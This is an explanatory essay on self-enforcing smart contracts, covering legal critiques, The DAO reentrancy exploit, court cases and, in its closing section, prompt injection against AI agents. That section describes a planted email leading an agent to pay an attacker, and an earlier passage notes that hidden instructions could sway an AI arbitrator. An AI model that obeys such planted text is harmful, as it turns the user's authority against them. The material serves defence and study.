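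Sklaroff, in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2017), found a precedent in electronic data interchange, a system from around 1970 that let companies exchange orders as structured computer messages. Commentators at the time expected it to replace paper contracts. It cut some costs, but people still made the deals and handled the exceptions. It is only a partial precedent for smart contracts, because it passed messages but couldn't hold the money itself.

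Max Raskin, a lawyer more sympathetic to smart contracts, replies in *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017) that most contracts end in performance, not in a dispute. He regards automation as a form of self-help, like building a wall against trespassers, and thinks it worthwhile where a lawsuit would cost more than the contract is worth. The contract for forty chairs may well be such a case. If Alice refused to pay, Bob might never sue her, so the alternative to the program is no remedy at all. Raskin's reply is much weaker for a five-year supply agreement, which is likely to face several disruptions like the burst water main.

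### Vague terms and unenforced ones

People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose. Karen Levy (2017), in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, cites interviews published in 1963 by the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay, in which businessmen often left terms vague even when a lot of money was at stake. They knew this was unwise, but they hoped to keep doing business together, and haggling over remote possibilities suggested a lack of trust. Levy notes that form contracts and company legal departments have spread since then, so businesses probably negotiate more carefully now.

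For the same reason, people often don't enforce the terms they have. If Bob is two days late one year, Alice may let it pass, and the next year he may lend her ten chairs for a wedding. An automatic $400 penalty would have saved her the trouble of asking for the money, but Bob might then not have lent her the chairs.

A programmer can deal with much of this by making enforcement a choice. In Miller and Stiegler's board game, nothing happens until a player moves, and a late delivery could likewise give Alice the option of claiming $400. But the option's holder decides whether to use it, and Levy points out that poor people often depend on the cost of enforcement for some leeway. A lender who wouldn't sue over a payment five days late may well disable the borrower's car over it. Levy grants that cheap enforcement also helps people who can't afford a lawyer. Whether it helps a particular person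 depends largely on whether they are owed money or owe it.

She describes another practice that code would make worse. Landlords and employers often include clauses that they know no court would uphold, and tenants and workers obey them because they don't know the law. A tenant who learns that a clause wouldn't hold up in court can ignore it, but if a smart lock carried it out, the tenant would still be locked out.

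### Bargains that a court would undo

In 1651 Thomas Hobbes argued that whoever performs first under an agreement has no assurance that the other party will perform too, unless some power can compel it. A program that holds assets in escrow provides that assurance without such a power. In *Contracts Ex Machina*, Werbach and Cornell (2017) accept that if contract law existed only to make people keep their promises, smart contracts might do this better than courts, which usually award money instead of ordering someone to perform. But they argue that contract law is a "remedial institution", meant to settle grievances after something has gone wrong.

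Suppose Bob threatens to hurt Alice's son unless she signs the café over to him for $1. Her digital signature is genuine and the dollar arrives, so the program transfers the title. A court would cancel the sale for duress. It might also cancel a sale if the seller lied about what was being sold, or if both sides made the same basic mistake. In *Bot Contracts*, Gerhardt and Thaw object to the name "smart contract" partly because these transactions lack many of the defences that people expect from a contract.

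Courts also protect people outside the contract by refusing to enforce agreements to sell heroin or to kill someone. A program that pays on delivery works the same way whether the goods are heroin or chairs.

The usual reply is that the law can still act against the people involved. Raskin gives the example of Richard Carlile, a British bookseller of the 1820s who sold banned books through a machine. Customers turned a dial to the title they wanted and put in their money, and the book dropped out. Carlile claimed that the contract was purely between the buyer and the machine, but the court convicted him and his employee.

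Raskin calls a smart contract "weak" if a court can change the result fairly easily, and "strong" if doing so is prohibitively difficult. A contract enforced by a device that stops a borrower's car is weak, because a judge can order the lender to switch the device off. Alice can also recover her café if the court can find Bob. But Szabo recommended self-enforcement particularly for strangers in different countries who may not know each other's names, and a court is least able to reverse a bad bargain between such people. If Alice knows Bob only by a pseudonym, she has little to gain from winning her case.

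### What the code means

Advocates often say that code at least avoids arguments over words. In one famous American case, a buyer who had ordered 100,000 pounds of frozen chicken expected young birds for broiling and frying, while the seller thought any chicken would do. The judge found evidence for both readings, and the buyer lost because it had not proved its own.

*All smart contracts are ambiguous* (Grimmelmann, 2019) argues that code has the same problem at a deeper level, because a program has meaning only if people agree on what its language means. The expression `3/2` gives 1 in version 2.7 of the programming language Python and 1.5 in version 3.7, and nothing in the expression shows which answer is right. Users of a blockchain also agree on its rules and sometimes change them. When Bitcoin's users disagreed about how large a block of transactions could be, the blockchain split in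 two, and a 32-megabyte block is now valid on one and invalid on the other.

This kind of disagreement is much rarer than a dispute over the word "chicken", and Grimmelmann allows that smart contracts may prove more predictable than legal ones. Bugs are a more common source of trouble. *Transactional Scripts in Contract Stacks* (Cohney and Hoffman, 2020) describes a program called Lockdrop, which held about $290 million of investors' money in 2019. One line checked that a new account contained exactly the amount the investor had sent. An attacker could have made the check fail and blocked the process permanently by sending a little money to the account in advance. Someone found the error before it did any harm.

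An expert could say exactly what that line of code would do, but the investors had also received a white paper that promised protection against a malicious attack. Cohney and Hoffman argue that courts can handle such a conflict by reading the code alongside everything else the promoters told investors, much as they already read an ordinary contract alongside related documents.

### A split contract for forty chairs

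Miller and Stiegler had already accepted part of the lawyers' case. They wrote that smart contracts could not express the "subtle richness" of contracts in natural language. As a remedy, they proposed the split contract, in which a program handles normal performance and a written part guides an arbiter if there is a dispute.

Alice and Bob could split their contract as follows. In the written part, Bob promises forty oak chairs "sound and fit for daily use in a café", and both accept Dana, a retired furniture dealer, as arbiter. It says that Dana may excuse delays outside Bob's control, that the loser pays her fee, and that the written part prevails if the program contradicts it. The contract host first checks that the escrow purse contains $4,000. The program might look like this:

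```
function makeSale(escrow, alicePurse, bobPurse, price, deadline, clock):
    state = "awaiting delivery"
    windowEnds = deadline + 7 days

    function pay(toBob):
        require toBob is a whole number from 0 to price
        state = "closed"
        bobPurse.deposit(toBob, escrow)
        alicePurse.deposit(price - toBob, escrow)

    carrier = on reportDelivery:
        require state is "awaiting delivery" and clock.now() <= deadline
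        state = "delivered"
        windowEnds = clock.now() + 7 days

    party =
        on dispute:
            require state is "awaiting delivery" or "delivered"
            require clock.now() < windowEnds
            state = "disputed"
        on settle:
            require clock.now() >= windowEnds
            if state is "delivered":           pay(price)
            if state is "awaiting delivery":   pay(0)

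    arbiter = on decide(toBob):
        require state is "disputed"
        pay(toBob)

    return carrier, party, arbiter
```

The carrier gets `carrier`, Dana gets `arbiter`, and Alice and Bob each get `party`. When the carrier reports delivery, Alice has seven days to inspect the chairs. If she doesn't complain, Bob sends `settle` and collects his money. If either of them sends `dispute` in time, the program holds the money until Dana sends a number.

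| What happens | Who decides | Bob gets | Alice gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chairs arrive on time and Alice is satisfied | The program | $4,000 | $0 |
| No chairs arrive and Bob doesn't respond | The program | $0 | $4,000 |
| Six of the forty chairs wobble, and Alice declares a dispute | Dana | $3,400 | $600 |
| A flood delays the chairs until 3 June, and Bob declares a dispute | Dana | $4,000 | $0 |

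Dana holds a narrow capability. She can't act until someone declares a dispute, and then she can only divide the $4,000 between two purses. If Bob bribes her, Alice can lose no more than she put in.

This design deals reasonably well with floods and vague terms. Alice can also overlook a wobbly chair by not complaining. But she might declare a dispute over nothing to pressure Bob into a discount, since he has to wait for his money while Dana investigates. Making the loser pay Dana's fee discourages this only if the program holds a deposit to cover it, which this short version doesn't.

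Other problems are beyond Dana's powers. If Alice finds out in August that the oak is painted pine, the program has already paid Bob. If a chair collapses and injures a customer, the damages may come to $50,000, but escrow never held more than $4,000. Alice or the customer then needs a court, and the written part of the contract helps show the court what the parties agreed. Gregory Klass, a contract scholar at Georgetown, notes that two businesses may sign a legal contract to govern their use of a smart contract, although scholars still disagree over whether code by itself counts as a contractual writing.

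### Wet code, dry code and AI arbitrators

Szabo (2006), in *Wet code and dry*, called anything that a brain interprets "wet code" and anything that a computer interprets "dry code". Law and traditional contracts are wet, while smart contracts are mostly dry. He added that dry code often has "surprisingly soggy portions", such as the menus and messages that explain a program to its user. A phishing email attacks these portions by misleading the user, without breaking the cryptography.

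Szabo expected dry code to take over the work of wet code "very slowly", one narrow skill at a time, and doubted that any single theory of artificial intelligence would give computers the rest. Language models have expanded what programs can do much faster than he expected. A model can read the written half of the chair contract, go through the messages and photographs, and produce a reasoned decision within minutes. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for documents-only construction disputes. It drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before the parties receive it.

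The main change is the arbiter's cost. If Dana charges $500, her fee is reasonable for a $4,000 order but far too high for a $40 one, so small contracts have had to be entirely automatic or go without protection. An arbiter that costs a dollar or two could make split contracts practical for purchases of almost any size. Contracts that previously could specify only dates and amounts could then use loose standards like "fit for daily use".

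Alice and Bob would still have to agree on the arbiter, and now also on who runs the model and which version to use, since two versions may produce different interpretations of the same clause. Bob could also try a thousand versions of his statement on his own copy of the model and submit the one that wins most often, which he can't do with Dana. He might hide instructions to the model in his evidence. A model that has only documents also can't inspect the chair, so if Alice's photographs show a cracked leg and Bob's don't, somebody may have to go and look.

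An AI arbitrator connected directly to the escrow would be even faster, but it would remove the human check that the American Arbitration Association kept. Giving up that check for speed seems reasonable for a $40 order but not for a house.

### Property and people outside the contract

Dana's decision, or a model's, binds only Alice and Bob, because only they agreed to accept it. If Bob stole the chairs from Carol, she can generally demand them back from Alice, even if the program ran correctly.

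Lawyers distinguish a personal right, which holds against a particular person, from a property right, which holds against everyone. Arruñada argues that people can trade personal rights on the strength of reputation and the hope of future business. Trade in property rights also needs an enforcer who is independent of everyone with a claim to that kind of asset, including people outside the deal. Without such an enforcer, people can at most trade personal rights on a blockchain. For example, a ledger entry may give Alice a good claim against Bob, but it does not defeat Carol's claim to the same asset.

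The argument is strongest for physical assets such as chairs and houses. It is weaker for assets that exist only on a ledger, which nobody can own without appearing there. *Property Without Law* (Bechtold, Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues, 2026) argues that automatic enforcement can give the owners of such assets something very like a property right without the law. The program attaches one term to the asset and a second that copies both terms into every later sale.

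The main example is an artist's share of resales. Suppose an artist sells Alice a digital picture with a 10 percent resale royalty. When Alice sells it to Bob for $3,000, the program sends the artist $300. When Bob sells it to Carol for $5,000, the artist gets $500, despite never having dealt with Bob or Carol. Under an ordinary American contract, Alice could leave the royalty out of her sale to Bob, and the artist could sue only Alice. European law gives artists a resale royalty that they can't waive. Its fixed rates start at 4 percent and fall as the price rises, and the royalty is capped at €12,500 per sale. With a program, the artist can choose any rate or no royalty.

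Bechtold and colleagues see benefits in this. A buyer can look up the terms attached to an asset, enforcement costs almost nothing, and people can create rights that suit them. For instance, a loan agreement may forbid the borrower to sell a machine. At present, if the borrower sells it anyway, the lender can usually claim only damages from the borrower and has no claim on the buyer. If a token represented the machine, a program could block any sale that the lender hadn't approved.

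The law has reasons for limiting property rights to a short list. The more kinds there are, the harder it is for a buyer to understand what comes with an asset. A public ledger makes the terms easier to find, but not easier to understand. Rights are also easier to divide than to put back together. If twenty people each hold a veto over the use of a building, any one of them can block a change that would benefit everybody else. A court can break the deadlock by awarding the objector money instead of upholding the veto. Early in the twentieth century, Californian courts refused to enforce old land restrictions where the neighbourhood had changed so much that enforcing them would have been oppressive, whereas a program would have kept enforcing them.

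Banks face a similar danger if deposits become tokens that customers can redeem automatically, because a regulator may have no way to pause a run. Bechtold and colleagues point out that the same technology could help if regulators required the tokens to carry a penalty for early withdrawal that removed the advantage of getting out first.

So far these rights have been easier to evade than the theory suggests. The online marketplace OpenSea offered automatic royalties on digital art, but buyers could put a token inside a new one and sell the new one elsewhere. Because the original token didn't move, the program didn't collect the royalty. OpenSea stopped collecting royalties in February 2024. A newer technical standard lets artists restrict which marketplaces can handle a token. A judge applying a resale right would probably have treated the sale of the new token as a sale of the art, without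 needing a new standard.

Bechtold and colleagues conclude that the state will still have to close loopholes and prevent abuses. They also expect automatic enforcement to change who goes to court. An artist who doesn't receive a royalty under an ordinary contract has to sue for it. If a program pays the royalty automatically, a seller who thinks it took too much has to sue to get the money back.

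## What happened when self-enforcing contracts met real money and real courts?

Ethereum, a blockchain that went live in July 2015, gave the public a contract host that no single company owned. Thousands of computers run every program posted to it, and a result counts only if enough of them agree. Users pay for each step a program runs, using Ethereum's own currency, ether. Nobody can change a posted program unless its author built in a way to do so.

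Ethereum's designers didn't base its security on capabilities. Every user and program has a public address, and a program can check which address a request came from. It usually looks up that address in a table to determine what to allow, much like an access control list.

Tokens show the difference. Most tokens on Ethereum follow the ERC-20 standard, in which one program holds a table of everybody's balances. Say Alice wants an exchange to trade 100 of her tokens. She has no purse to hand over, so she sends the token program the message `approve(exchange, 100)`, which records that the exchange may take up to 100 from her account. The exchange then sends `transferFrom(Alice, exchange, 100)`. The token program checks that the request came from the exchange and that the allowance is large enough, then moves the tokens.

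Users pay a fee for each approval, so many services ask for an unlimited allowance. The exchange then has permission to take every token of that kind that Alice owns, including any she buys later. If a programmer mistakenly lets customers choose which account the exchange draws on, Bob can choose Alice's. The token program will allow the transfer because the request comes from the exchange, which has become a confused deputy. In January 2024 an attacker took about $3.3 million from people who had given unlimited allowances to Socket, a service for moving tokens between blockchains.

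Even reducing an allowance is risky. If Alice lowers a dishonest exchange's allowance from 100 tokens to 50, the exchange can see her message before it takes effect, withdraw the 100 first, and then withdraw another 50. With Miller's design, she would send the exchange a payment purse containing 100 tokens. The exchange could never take more than that, and there would be no leftover allowance for her to cancel.

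### The DAO

The first large test of a self-enforcing contract on Ethereum was The DAO (short for "decentralized autonomous organization"), an investment fund without managers. It opened on 30 April 2016. People bought its tokens with ether and were supposed to vote on which projects to finance. The fund raised about 12 million ether, which was worth roughly $150 million at the time and made up about 14 percent of all ether in existence. Under its terms, the code took precedence over any description of it.

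Investors who disagreed with the majority could leave with their share. The mistake was in the order of the steps, which this simplified version keeps:

```
on withdraw, from caller:
    amount = balance[caller]
    require amount > 0
    send amount to caller
    balance[caller] = 0
```

When one Ethereum program sends ether to another, the recipient's code can run before the sender's next line does. Suppose the fund holds 100 ether, 10 of which belong to Mallet, and Mallet collects the money with a program that requests another withdrawal whenever it receives ether.

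| Step | Ether in the fund | Mallet's recorded balance | Mallet has received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| The first withdrawal pays out | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| A second starts before the first has finished, and pays out | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| A third starts before the second has finished, and pays out | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| Mallet stops asking, and all three withdrawals finish | 70 | 0 | 30 |

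The balance is still 10 at each withdrawal because none of the earlier ones has reached the last line. In the real program, the repeated step moved ether into a new fund that the attacker controlled, and a separate small payment let the attacker's code interrupt. Swapping the last two lines of the simplified version would fix it, since the balance would be zero by the second request. Ethereum programmers now learn this order as "checks-effects-interactions", in which a program checks the request, updates its own records, and only then contacts anyone else.

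On 17 June 2016 the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million.

### Rewriting the ledger

The DAO's rules stopped anyone from taking money out of a new fund for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue. Developers first proposed freezing the attacker's ether, but dropped the plan when researchers found that it would let attackers clog the network. They then proposed changing the ledger. In an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, about 87 percent was in favour, although the voters held only a small fraction of all ether.

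On 20 July 2016 most of the computers switched to software that moved the fund's ether, including what the attacker had taken, into a program that paid investors back at one ether per 100 tokens. Nothing in The DAO's code permitted this. A person claiming to be the attacker had published an open letter, which nobody authenticated, arguing that the withdrawals followed the terms and that reversing them would amount to seizure. Given what the terms said about the code, the argument was stronger than it sounds. Some users agreed with its principle and kept running the old software. Their ledger still exists as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the ether.

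People enforced The DAO's code, and they could stop enforcing it. The same was true of Miller and Stiegler's scheme of seven hosts, since five hosts could vote for an outcome that the program hadn't produced. On Ethereum, the people running the computers openly discussed the program's result and decided it was unacceptable.

That helped The DAO's investors, but it was a poor substitute for a court. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a program that many wallets made by the company Parity relied on, freezing more than 500,000 ether. The owners asked for a similar rescue. They had at least as good a case, since no one else would have had to give anything up, but the community turned them down. There was no rule to explain why only one group got its money back. Someone who loses $10,000 to a bug has practically no chance of persuading thousands of strangers to change their software.

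### One plan interrupting another

Miller had described this kind of hazard in his dissertation, *Robust Composition*, ten years before The DAO. He called it plan interference. It occurs when a program is partway through one plan, with its records in a temporary state, and another plan starts and relies on those records.

His example is an object that stores a status and notifies a list of listeners whenever the status changes. Suppose the status is an account balance that rises from 100 to 200. The object notifies the first listener, which responds by spending 50. The balance falls to 150, and the object immediately notifies both listeners. It then resumes the first round of notifications and sends the second listener the old balance of 200. The second listener now has the wrong balance, even though no one attacked the program and each line of it makes sense by itself.

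Miller's remedy, in E, was to have each vat finish one message before starting the next, and to let programs queue outgoing messages instead of calling recipients immediately. A withdrawal written this way would queue the payment, set Mallet's balance to zero, and finish. Mallet's second request would arrive later and get nothing.

Capabilities alone would not have prevented the attack on The DAO. Mallet is entitled to request a withdrawal and doesn't need to forge a reference or borrow anyone else's authority. E also permits immediate calls between objects in the same vat, as its classic mint shows. The protection comes from delayed messages, a practice that developed in the capability community. Van Cutsem's talk *Capability-based Financial Instruments* reviews ten Agoric contracts and lists delayed messages to untrusted parties among their common patterns, comparing it to the checks-effects-interactions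 rule on Ethereum.

A programmer can still reintroduce the old flaw. If the program queues the payment and waits for confirmation before setting the balance to zero, Mallet's second request can arrive during the wait.

Least authority might have limited the damage. If each investor's ether had stayed in a separate purse, and the withdrawal code could reach only the caller's purse, Mallet could have taken only his own 10 ether. But people had joined The DAO to pool their money, and some code has to have authority over the pool.

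### A deal or a refund

Agoric responded by keeping users' money out of the contract's control. Its framework, Zoe, holds the assets instead. Each user makes an offer that states what they will give and what they want in return. If Alice offers $10 for seven shares, Zoe holds the $10. The contract can only request that Zoe reassign assets among the parties. Zoe does so only if the total amount of each asset stays the same and everyone who made an offer ends up with either at least what they wanted or at least what they gave. Agoric calls the second condition "offer safety".

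| What the contract proposes for Alice | Zoe's response |
|---|---|
| Seven shares and no money | Allows it |
| Seven shares and $1 back | Allows it |
| No shares and $10 back | Allows it |
| Five shares and $3 back | Refuses |
| Nothing | Refuses |

Alice's offer also specifies when she can leave, such as whenever she likes or after a deadline, so a stuck contract needn't hold her $10 forever.

Zoe improves on the escrow agent of 2013, whose code Alice had to trust with whatever she put in. With Zoe, a careless or malicious contract can't take her $10 and give her nothing, and she doesn't have to read the contract to know that. She still has to trust Zoe and the two issuers, and to find out for herself whether seven shares are worth $10.

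Zoe's rule would have done little for investors in The DAO, though. An investor offered ether for tokens and received them, so her offer was complete before the attacker emptied the pool. The tokens then lost most of their backing, but Zoe guarantees only the quantity of tokens, not their value. The rule works very well for a brief exchange but much less well for a fund that looks after people's money for years.

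### What token sales promised and what they coded

A more ordinary problem than the DAO's unintended behavior is code that leaves out what its developers promised. In 2017 hundreds of new businesses raised money by selling tokens, and many told buyers that software would protect them. *Coin-Operated Capitalism* (Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) examined the 50 sales that raised the most that year, about $2.6 billion in total. It compared what the sellers had told the public in white papers, sale agreements and blog posts with the published code. The researchers could audit the code of 45 tokens.

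They looked for three protections. A supply limit stops the seller from creating more tokens and diluting everyone else's. "Burning" destroys some tokens, which makes the rest scarcer. Vesting releases the founders' tokens gradually, so they can't sell everything in the first week and disappear.

| Promise | Sales that made it | Found in the code | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited supply | 40 | 29 | 11 |
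| Burning | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| Vesting | 36 | 11 | 25 |

Vesting is the promise that matters most if the founders turn out to be dishonest, and it had the worst record. The code for Kin, a token from the messaging company Kik, released Kik's 30 percent share at a tenth per quarter, as the white paper described. Another 60 percent was for a foundation, under its own detailed schedule, but Cohney and colleagues couldn't find that schedule anywhere in the code.

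They also found that in 12 of the 50 sales somebody could change the token's code afterwards, and that only four of those 12 had told buyers. Polybius, which planned to build a digital bank, had mentioned changes in connection with voting by token holders. Its code went much further, letting the owner propose a new set of rules that took effect after three days for every holder who hadn't opted out. This is close to Szabo's smart fine print, except that anyone could have read the code.

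Hardly anybody checked the code. Tokens whose sellers promised vesting earned better returns than those whose sellers didn't, but whether the promise was in the code made no consistent difference. Only one of the five most popular websites that rated token sales considered the code at all, and it did so superficially. A public program makes a contract observable in Szabo's sense only if somebody reads it, and most buyers relied on the white paper, as they would have relied on a prospectus.

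The study covered only the biggest sales of one boom year. The researchers took the position of "a sophisticated, but time-constrained, investor", so they may have missed some protections. They invited corrections, but it would take many to make 11 out of 36 a good record.

### A price of ten bitcoin

People may go to court when a program's outcome surprises them badly enough, as the legal critics of smart contracts had expected. In the leading case, from Singapore, the court had to decide whether a trade between two programs should stand, although the case involved an ordinary exchange with its own private ledger.

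On 19 April 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine cut its software off from outside prices, and most of the usual orders disappeared. Quoine's system then flagged some customers who had borrowed ether as having too little collateral, and it bought ether on their behalf to repay the loans. B2C2, a trading firm, was almost the only seller. Its program was set to ask 10 bitcoin per ether if market data ran short, and it sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, some 250 times the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

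Quoine's terms stated that a completed order was irreversible, but Quoine argued that there was no valid contract because the customers would never knowingly have agreed to such a price. A court can cancel a contract for a mistake like this if the other side knew about it. But B2C2's trades were made by a program, which can't know anything, and no human at B2C2 knew about them as they happened.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what B2C2's programmer had known from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the figure of 10 as a precaution and had not planned to exploit anyone's mistake. By four to one, the court held that the trades stood and that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on seeing the price, and he considered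 the answer obvious. The ruling is final because Singapore has no higher court.

B2C2's victory is slightly awkward for people who want contracts without courts. Quoine undid the program's outcome within a day, and B2C2 needed judges to hold Quoine to a sentence in its written terms.

The majority's test also depends on the program being predictable. B2C2's software did exactly what its programmer had specified, so it was reasonable to rely on his knowledge. That would be much less reasonable if the software were a language model that chose its own prices. The trial judge had already said that the law might have to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

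### Borrowing without a promise to repay

Most of the American cases have been criminal, so courts had to decide whether someone had committed fraud. Mango Markets was a program that let people borrow cryptocurrency against collateral. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of Mango's token and used his inflated holdings as collateral to borrow about $110 million. He called this a "successful and legal trading strategy".

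DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that a jury convicted Eisenberg of wire fraud, commodities fraud and market manipulation in 2024, and that Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three verdicts in 2025. He set aside the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district, a reason unrelated to the code. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found no lie. Mango had no terms of service, and no one had asked Eisenberg to promise to repay. Eisenberg had pressed a button marked "borrow", but the judge thought it could just as well have been marked "access collateral". The program itself had measured the collateral's market value.

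The prosecutors appealed. In a filing of 22 December 2025, they argued that "borrow" ordinarily implies repayment, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid. They also compared the program to the software a bank uses to approve loans, which people can defraud. The appeal was apparently still undecided in early December 2026.

The user guide looks like the prosecutors' best point. It raises the question of whether the code is the whole agreement or one document among several, which Cohney and Hoffman discussed in connection with Lockdrop. Subramanian considered the button almost in isolation.

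The prosecutors added that people had always controlled Mango's program and could pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's trades. Such interventions continued after The DAO. DL News also reports that Gnosis Chain, a smaller blockchain, changed its ledger to recover $9 million lost in an attack on the exchange Balancer.

Mango's token holders had first tried to settle the matter themselves by voting for a deal that let Eisenberg keep about $47 million if he returned the rest. Cohney and Hoffman found that people who lost money through coding errors had often made similar bargains, paying those who gained to undo the transaction. But after Eisenberg's arrest, Mango sued him for the $47 million, and his lawyers replied that the vote had settled the dispute, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets Wants Eisenberg To Pay Up*. Mango had operated without terms of service, and it was now asking a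 judge to decide whether it had made a contract.

### Twelve seconds

Another acquittal concerned the way trades get onto Ethereum. Some traders run programs that watch for large orders, buy just before one goes through and sell just after. They send their trades in a sealed bundle through an intermediary program called a relay. The relay is supposed to open the bundle only when the computer that will add the next block of transactions has committed to using that bundle.

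Prosecutors alleged that in April 2023 Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at MIT, got a relay to open a bundle of trades early by sending it a commitment with false entries. According to the indictment, they then rearranged the trades and took $25 million in 12 seconds, leaving the traders with nearly worthless tokens. The first trial ended in November 2025 with a hung jury. A judge has since acquitted both men (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). The decision depended on a bug in the relay, according to Chowdhary (2026) in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*. The false entries did not affect what the relay did.

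Both American acquittals favored advocates of the view that "code is law", meaning that anything a program allows is permitted, but the reasoning behind them gives that view limited support. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters. One judge found no false statement, and the other case depended on entries that had no effect. Neither result means that the defendants were entitled to the money. A civil court, which applies different rules and a lower standard of proof, could still order someone in their position to give it back.

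Not every defendant relies on the code. In September 2026 a Maryland security consultant went on trial in Manhattan, accused of taking about $53 million through bugs in an exchange called Uranium Finance. According to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*, his lawyer argued that the government couldn't prove "whose fingers were on the keyboard", a defence that could be raised in an ordinary theft case.

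### Faster attackers and slower proofs

People found the flaws that led to all of these disputes, but AI systems can now do much of that work. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported tests on simulated copies of 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited since 2020. Ten models together exploited 207 of them. Two of the models also searched 2,849 recently posted contracts with no known problems and found two new flaws, worth under $4,000 in total. In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm reported that the success rate on a similar test had risen from about 32 percent to about 72 percent in six months, and stronger models have come out since.

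The cost of an attack, which Szabo weighs against the gain, is falling. A contract holding $5,000 used to be safe because no expert would spend a week on it. It isn't safe if a search costs a few dollars and a program can repeat it across thousands of contracts. Authors can run the same models on their own code before posting it, but contracts already on the ledger are harder to protect. If nobody can change a contract, nobody can repair it, and if the owner can change it, users must again trust the owner, as Polybius's users did.

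The more thorough defence is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated requirement, but it remains the exception. Some of the largest lending and exchange programs pay for it, and specialists verified the contract that collects deposits from the operators of the computers that run Ethereum. Most contracts get at best a review by a security firm, and there seems to be no reliable count of how many have proofs. On Etherscan, a popular site for looking up Ethereum contracts, "verified" means only that the published source code matches the running program. Lockdrop had a bug despite a certificate from a professional audit, and Cohney and Hoffman quote the coder who found it as expecting that even audited contracts will almost always contain more bugs.

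A proof also helps only if it covers the right requirement. Trying to prove that nobody could withdraw more than their share would have exposed the flaw in The DAO before it opened. But a proof that Mango's program lent money strictly according to the market value of the collateral would have succeeded, and Eisenberg could still have borrowed the $110 million.

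## Can capabilities stop an AI agent from being turned against its user?

An AI agent is a language model that acts on someone's behalf through software tools, such as a mail program or a bank's payment service. The model receives its user's request and everything it reads afterwards as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that he named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also mixes trusted commands with untrusted text.

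Suppose Alice gives an agent access to her mail and her bank account. She asks it to pay Bob's latest invoice, which should be about $80. Mallet has sent her a message with a planted instruction to pay $900 into his account. The agent reads that message while looking for the invoice and sends Mallet the money. The bank allows the payment because the agent is using Alice's login.

The agent is a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing records. Mallet had no right to Alice's money, but the agent did, and it used that right for him. The security company Semgrep makes the same comparison in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), and the subtitle of *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) refers to "confused-deputy failures" in agent software.

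An agent is harder to protect than the compiler was. The customer could misuse the compiler only where it accepted a file name, but any sentence an agent reads might trigger any of its tools. Semgrep points out that an agent connected to mail, files, a database and a command line has the combined authority of all four, so an instruction planted in an email can run commands on the user's computer.

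### Three defences against the same message

Alice's software could tell the model never to follow instructions it finds in her mail. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such a reminder in *AutoDojo*. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking and travel tasks while exposed to planted instructions meant to divert them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, the attacks succeeded in 196 of 389 cases without the reminder and in 175 with it.

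Newer models resist attacks much better on their own. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks on each of several models in a modified AgentDojo. None worked on GPT-5.5, and 1.5 percent worked on Claude Fable 5. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed. In a large public competition the paper cites, people who adapted their attacks succeeded against every leading model tested. Even a low success rate can be too high when attackers can easily make many attempts, and Willison writes that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". If each planted message had an independent 1.5 percent chance of working, an attacker who sent 100 would have about a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

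Alice could instead give the agent narrower permissions, such as reading mail and paying only people she has paid before, up to a daily limit. The bank's software enforces the payment restrictions, so nothing Mallet writes can change them. But the permissions have to cover everything Alice uses the agent for. If it also pays her rent of $1,500, the daily limit must be at least $1,500, and if she once bought a bicycle from Mallet, the agent can pay him.

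A system called Progent narrows the agent's permissions for each request. A language model drafts and updates a list of allowed actions, and an ordinary program enforces it. In the same test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Ma and colleagues found that 6 of the 389 attacks got past Progent. The agent completed 33 of 57 ordinary tasks with Progent, compared with 36 without any defence.

The third option is to give the agent capabilities for this one task. Alice's software hands it a read-only reference to her mailbox and a forwarder that can move up to $100 from her purse to Bob's. The agent may still read Mallet's message and try to obey it, but it can't pay Mallet because it has no reference to his account or to Alice's main purse. It could still overpay Bob by $20 or give Alice a false report.

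| Defence | What protects the money | The most Mallet can get |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to refuse | The model's response to his message | Everything in the account |
| Narrower permissions | A limit wide enough for all of Alice's tasks | $1,500 a day, if he is an approved payee |
| Capabilities for the task | The agent has no way to pay him | Nothing |

Somebody has to choose those capabilities, preferably before the agent reads any mail. Semgrep proposes that agents request them for each task. In its example, an agent asks for five minutes of read access to a folder of quarterly reports. One report contains an instruction to delete all files, but the agent's attempt fails because it has no capability to delete anything. However, an agent that has already read a planted instruction might request the capabilities needed to carry it out, so the program that grants requests needs a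 good policy. The proposal also lets software fall back on ambient authority during the first two stages of adoption.

The forwarder works because Alice already knows Bob's account. If Bob is a new plumber whose account number appears only in his invoice, she has no reference to give the agent. The agent has to take the number from the mail, where Mallet may have altered it.

### How CaMeL handles a request

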